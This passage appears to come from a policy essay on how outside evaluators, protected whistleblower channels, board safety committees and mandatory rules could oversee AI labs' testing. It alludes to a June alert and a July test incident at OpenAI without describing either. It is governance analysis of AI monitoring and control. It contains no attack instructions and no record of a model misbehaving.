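The events of 27 June show that an embedded evaluator would need to see an alert on the same day, be free to question the people who handled it, and be able to take a disagreement to someone with the power to stop the run. Someone who received only a monthly summary might have read that staff had investigated an alert and found that it came from a test.

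An evaluator also needs a contract that does not depend on pleasing the people who run the tests, and permission to publish the main conclusions. Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of a security flaw could help an attacker. But the company should not be able to remove a finding just because it is embarrassing. A third party, such as a government institute, could settle disputes by deciding which details are dangerous.

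Employees also need a safe way to reach these outsiders. Shortly before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information. Bot Mutiny notes that TechCrunch, which reported Robinson's resignation, described no connection between the two events, and the dismissals may have been justified. Even so, other employees may now be less sure what they can say and to whom. NASA's aviation reporting system addresses this problem by separating the body that receives reports from the one that punishes, and by telling people exactly what they can expect if they report. AI companies could give an outside body the same role and state in every employment contract that staff may report to it.

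Company boards can provide another check. 华尔街见闻 reports that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation on 9 September and sits on the committee with the final say on safety decisions. Robinson's essay cites Christiano's warning that rapid progress could soon lead to an irreversible loss of control. He is therefore a sincere critic with formal authority, and Nemeth's experiments suggest that sincere critics are better than people assigned to play the role. But a committee that meets occasionally can question only what its members hear about, and in early July even the leaders of OpenAI's incident response did not know about the message board.

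Voluntary arrangements also last only as long as the company wants them. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, commits OpenAI to working with Congress on mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Such rules would prevent a careful company from losing ground to a careless one, though a company that helps write them may favour requirements it already meets. Rules that applied only to released models would not have covered the July test.

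A regulator or board member can check whether embedded evaluators have really started work by asking the company for the date an evaluator first read a live alert and the name of a test it stopped or changed because an evaluator objected. They can also ask the evaluators, without the company present, which systems they have asked to see but not been shown.
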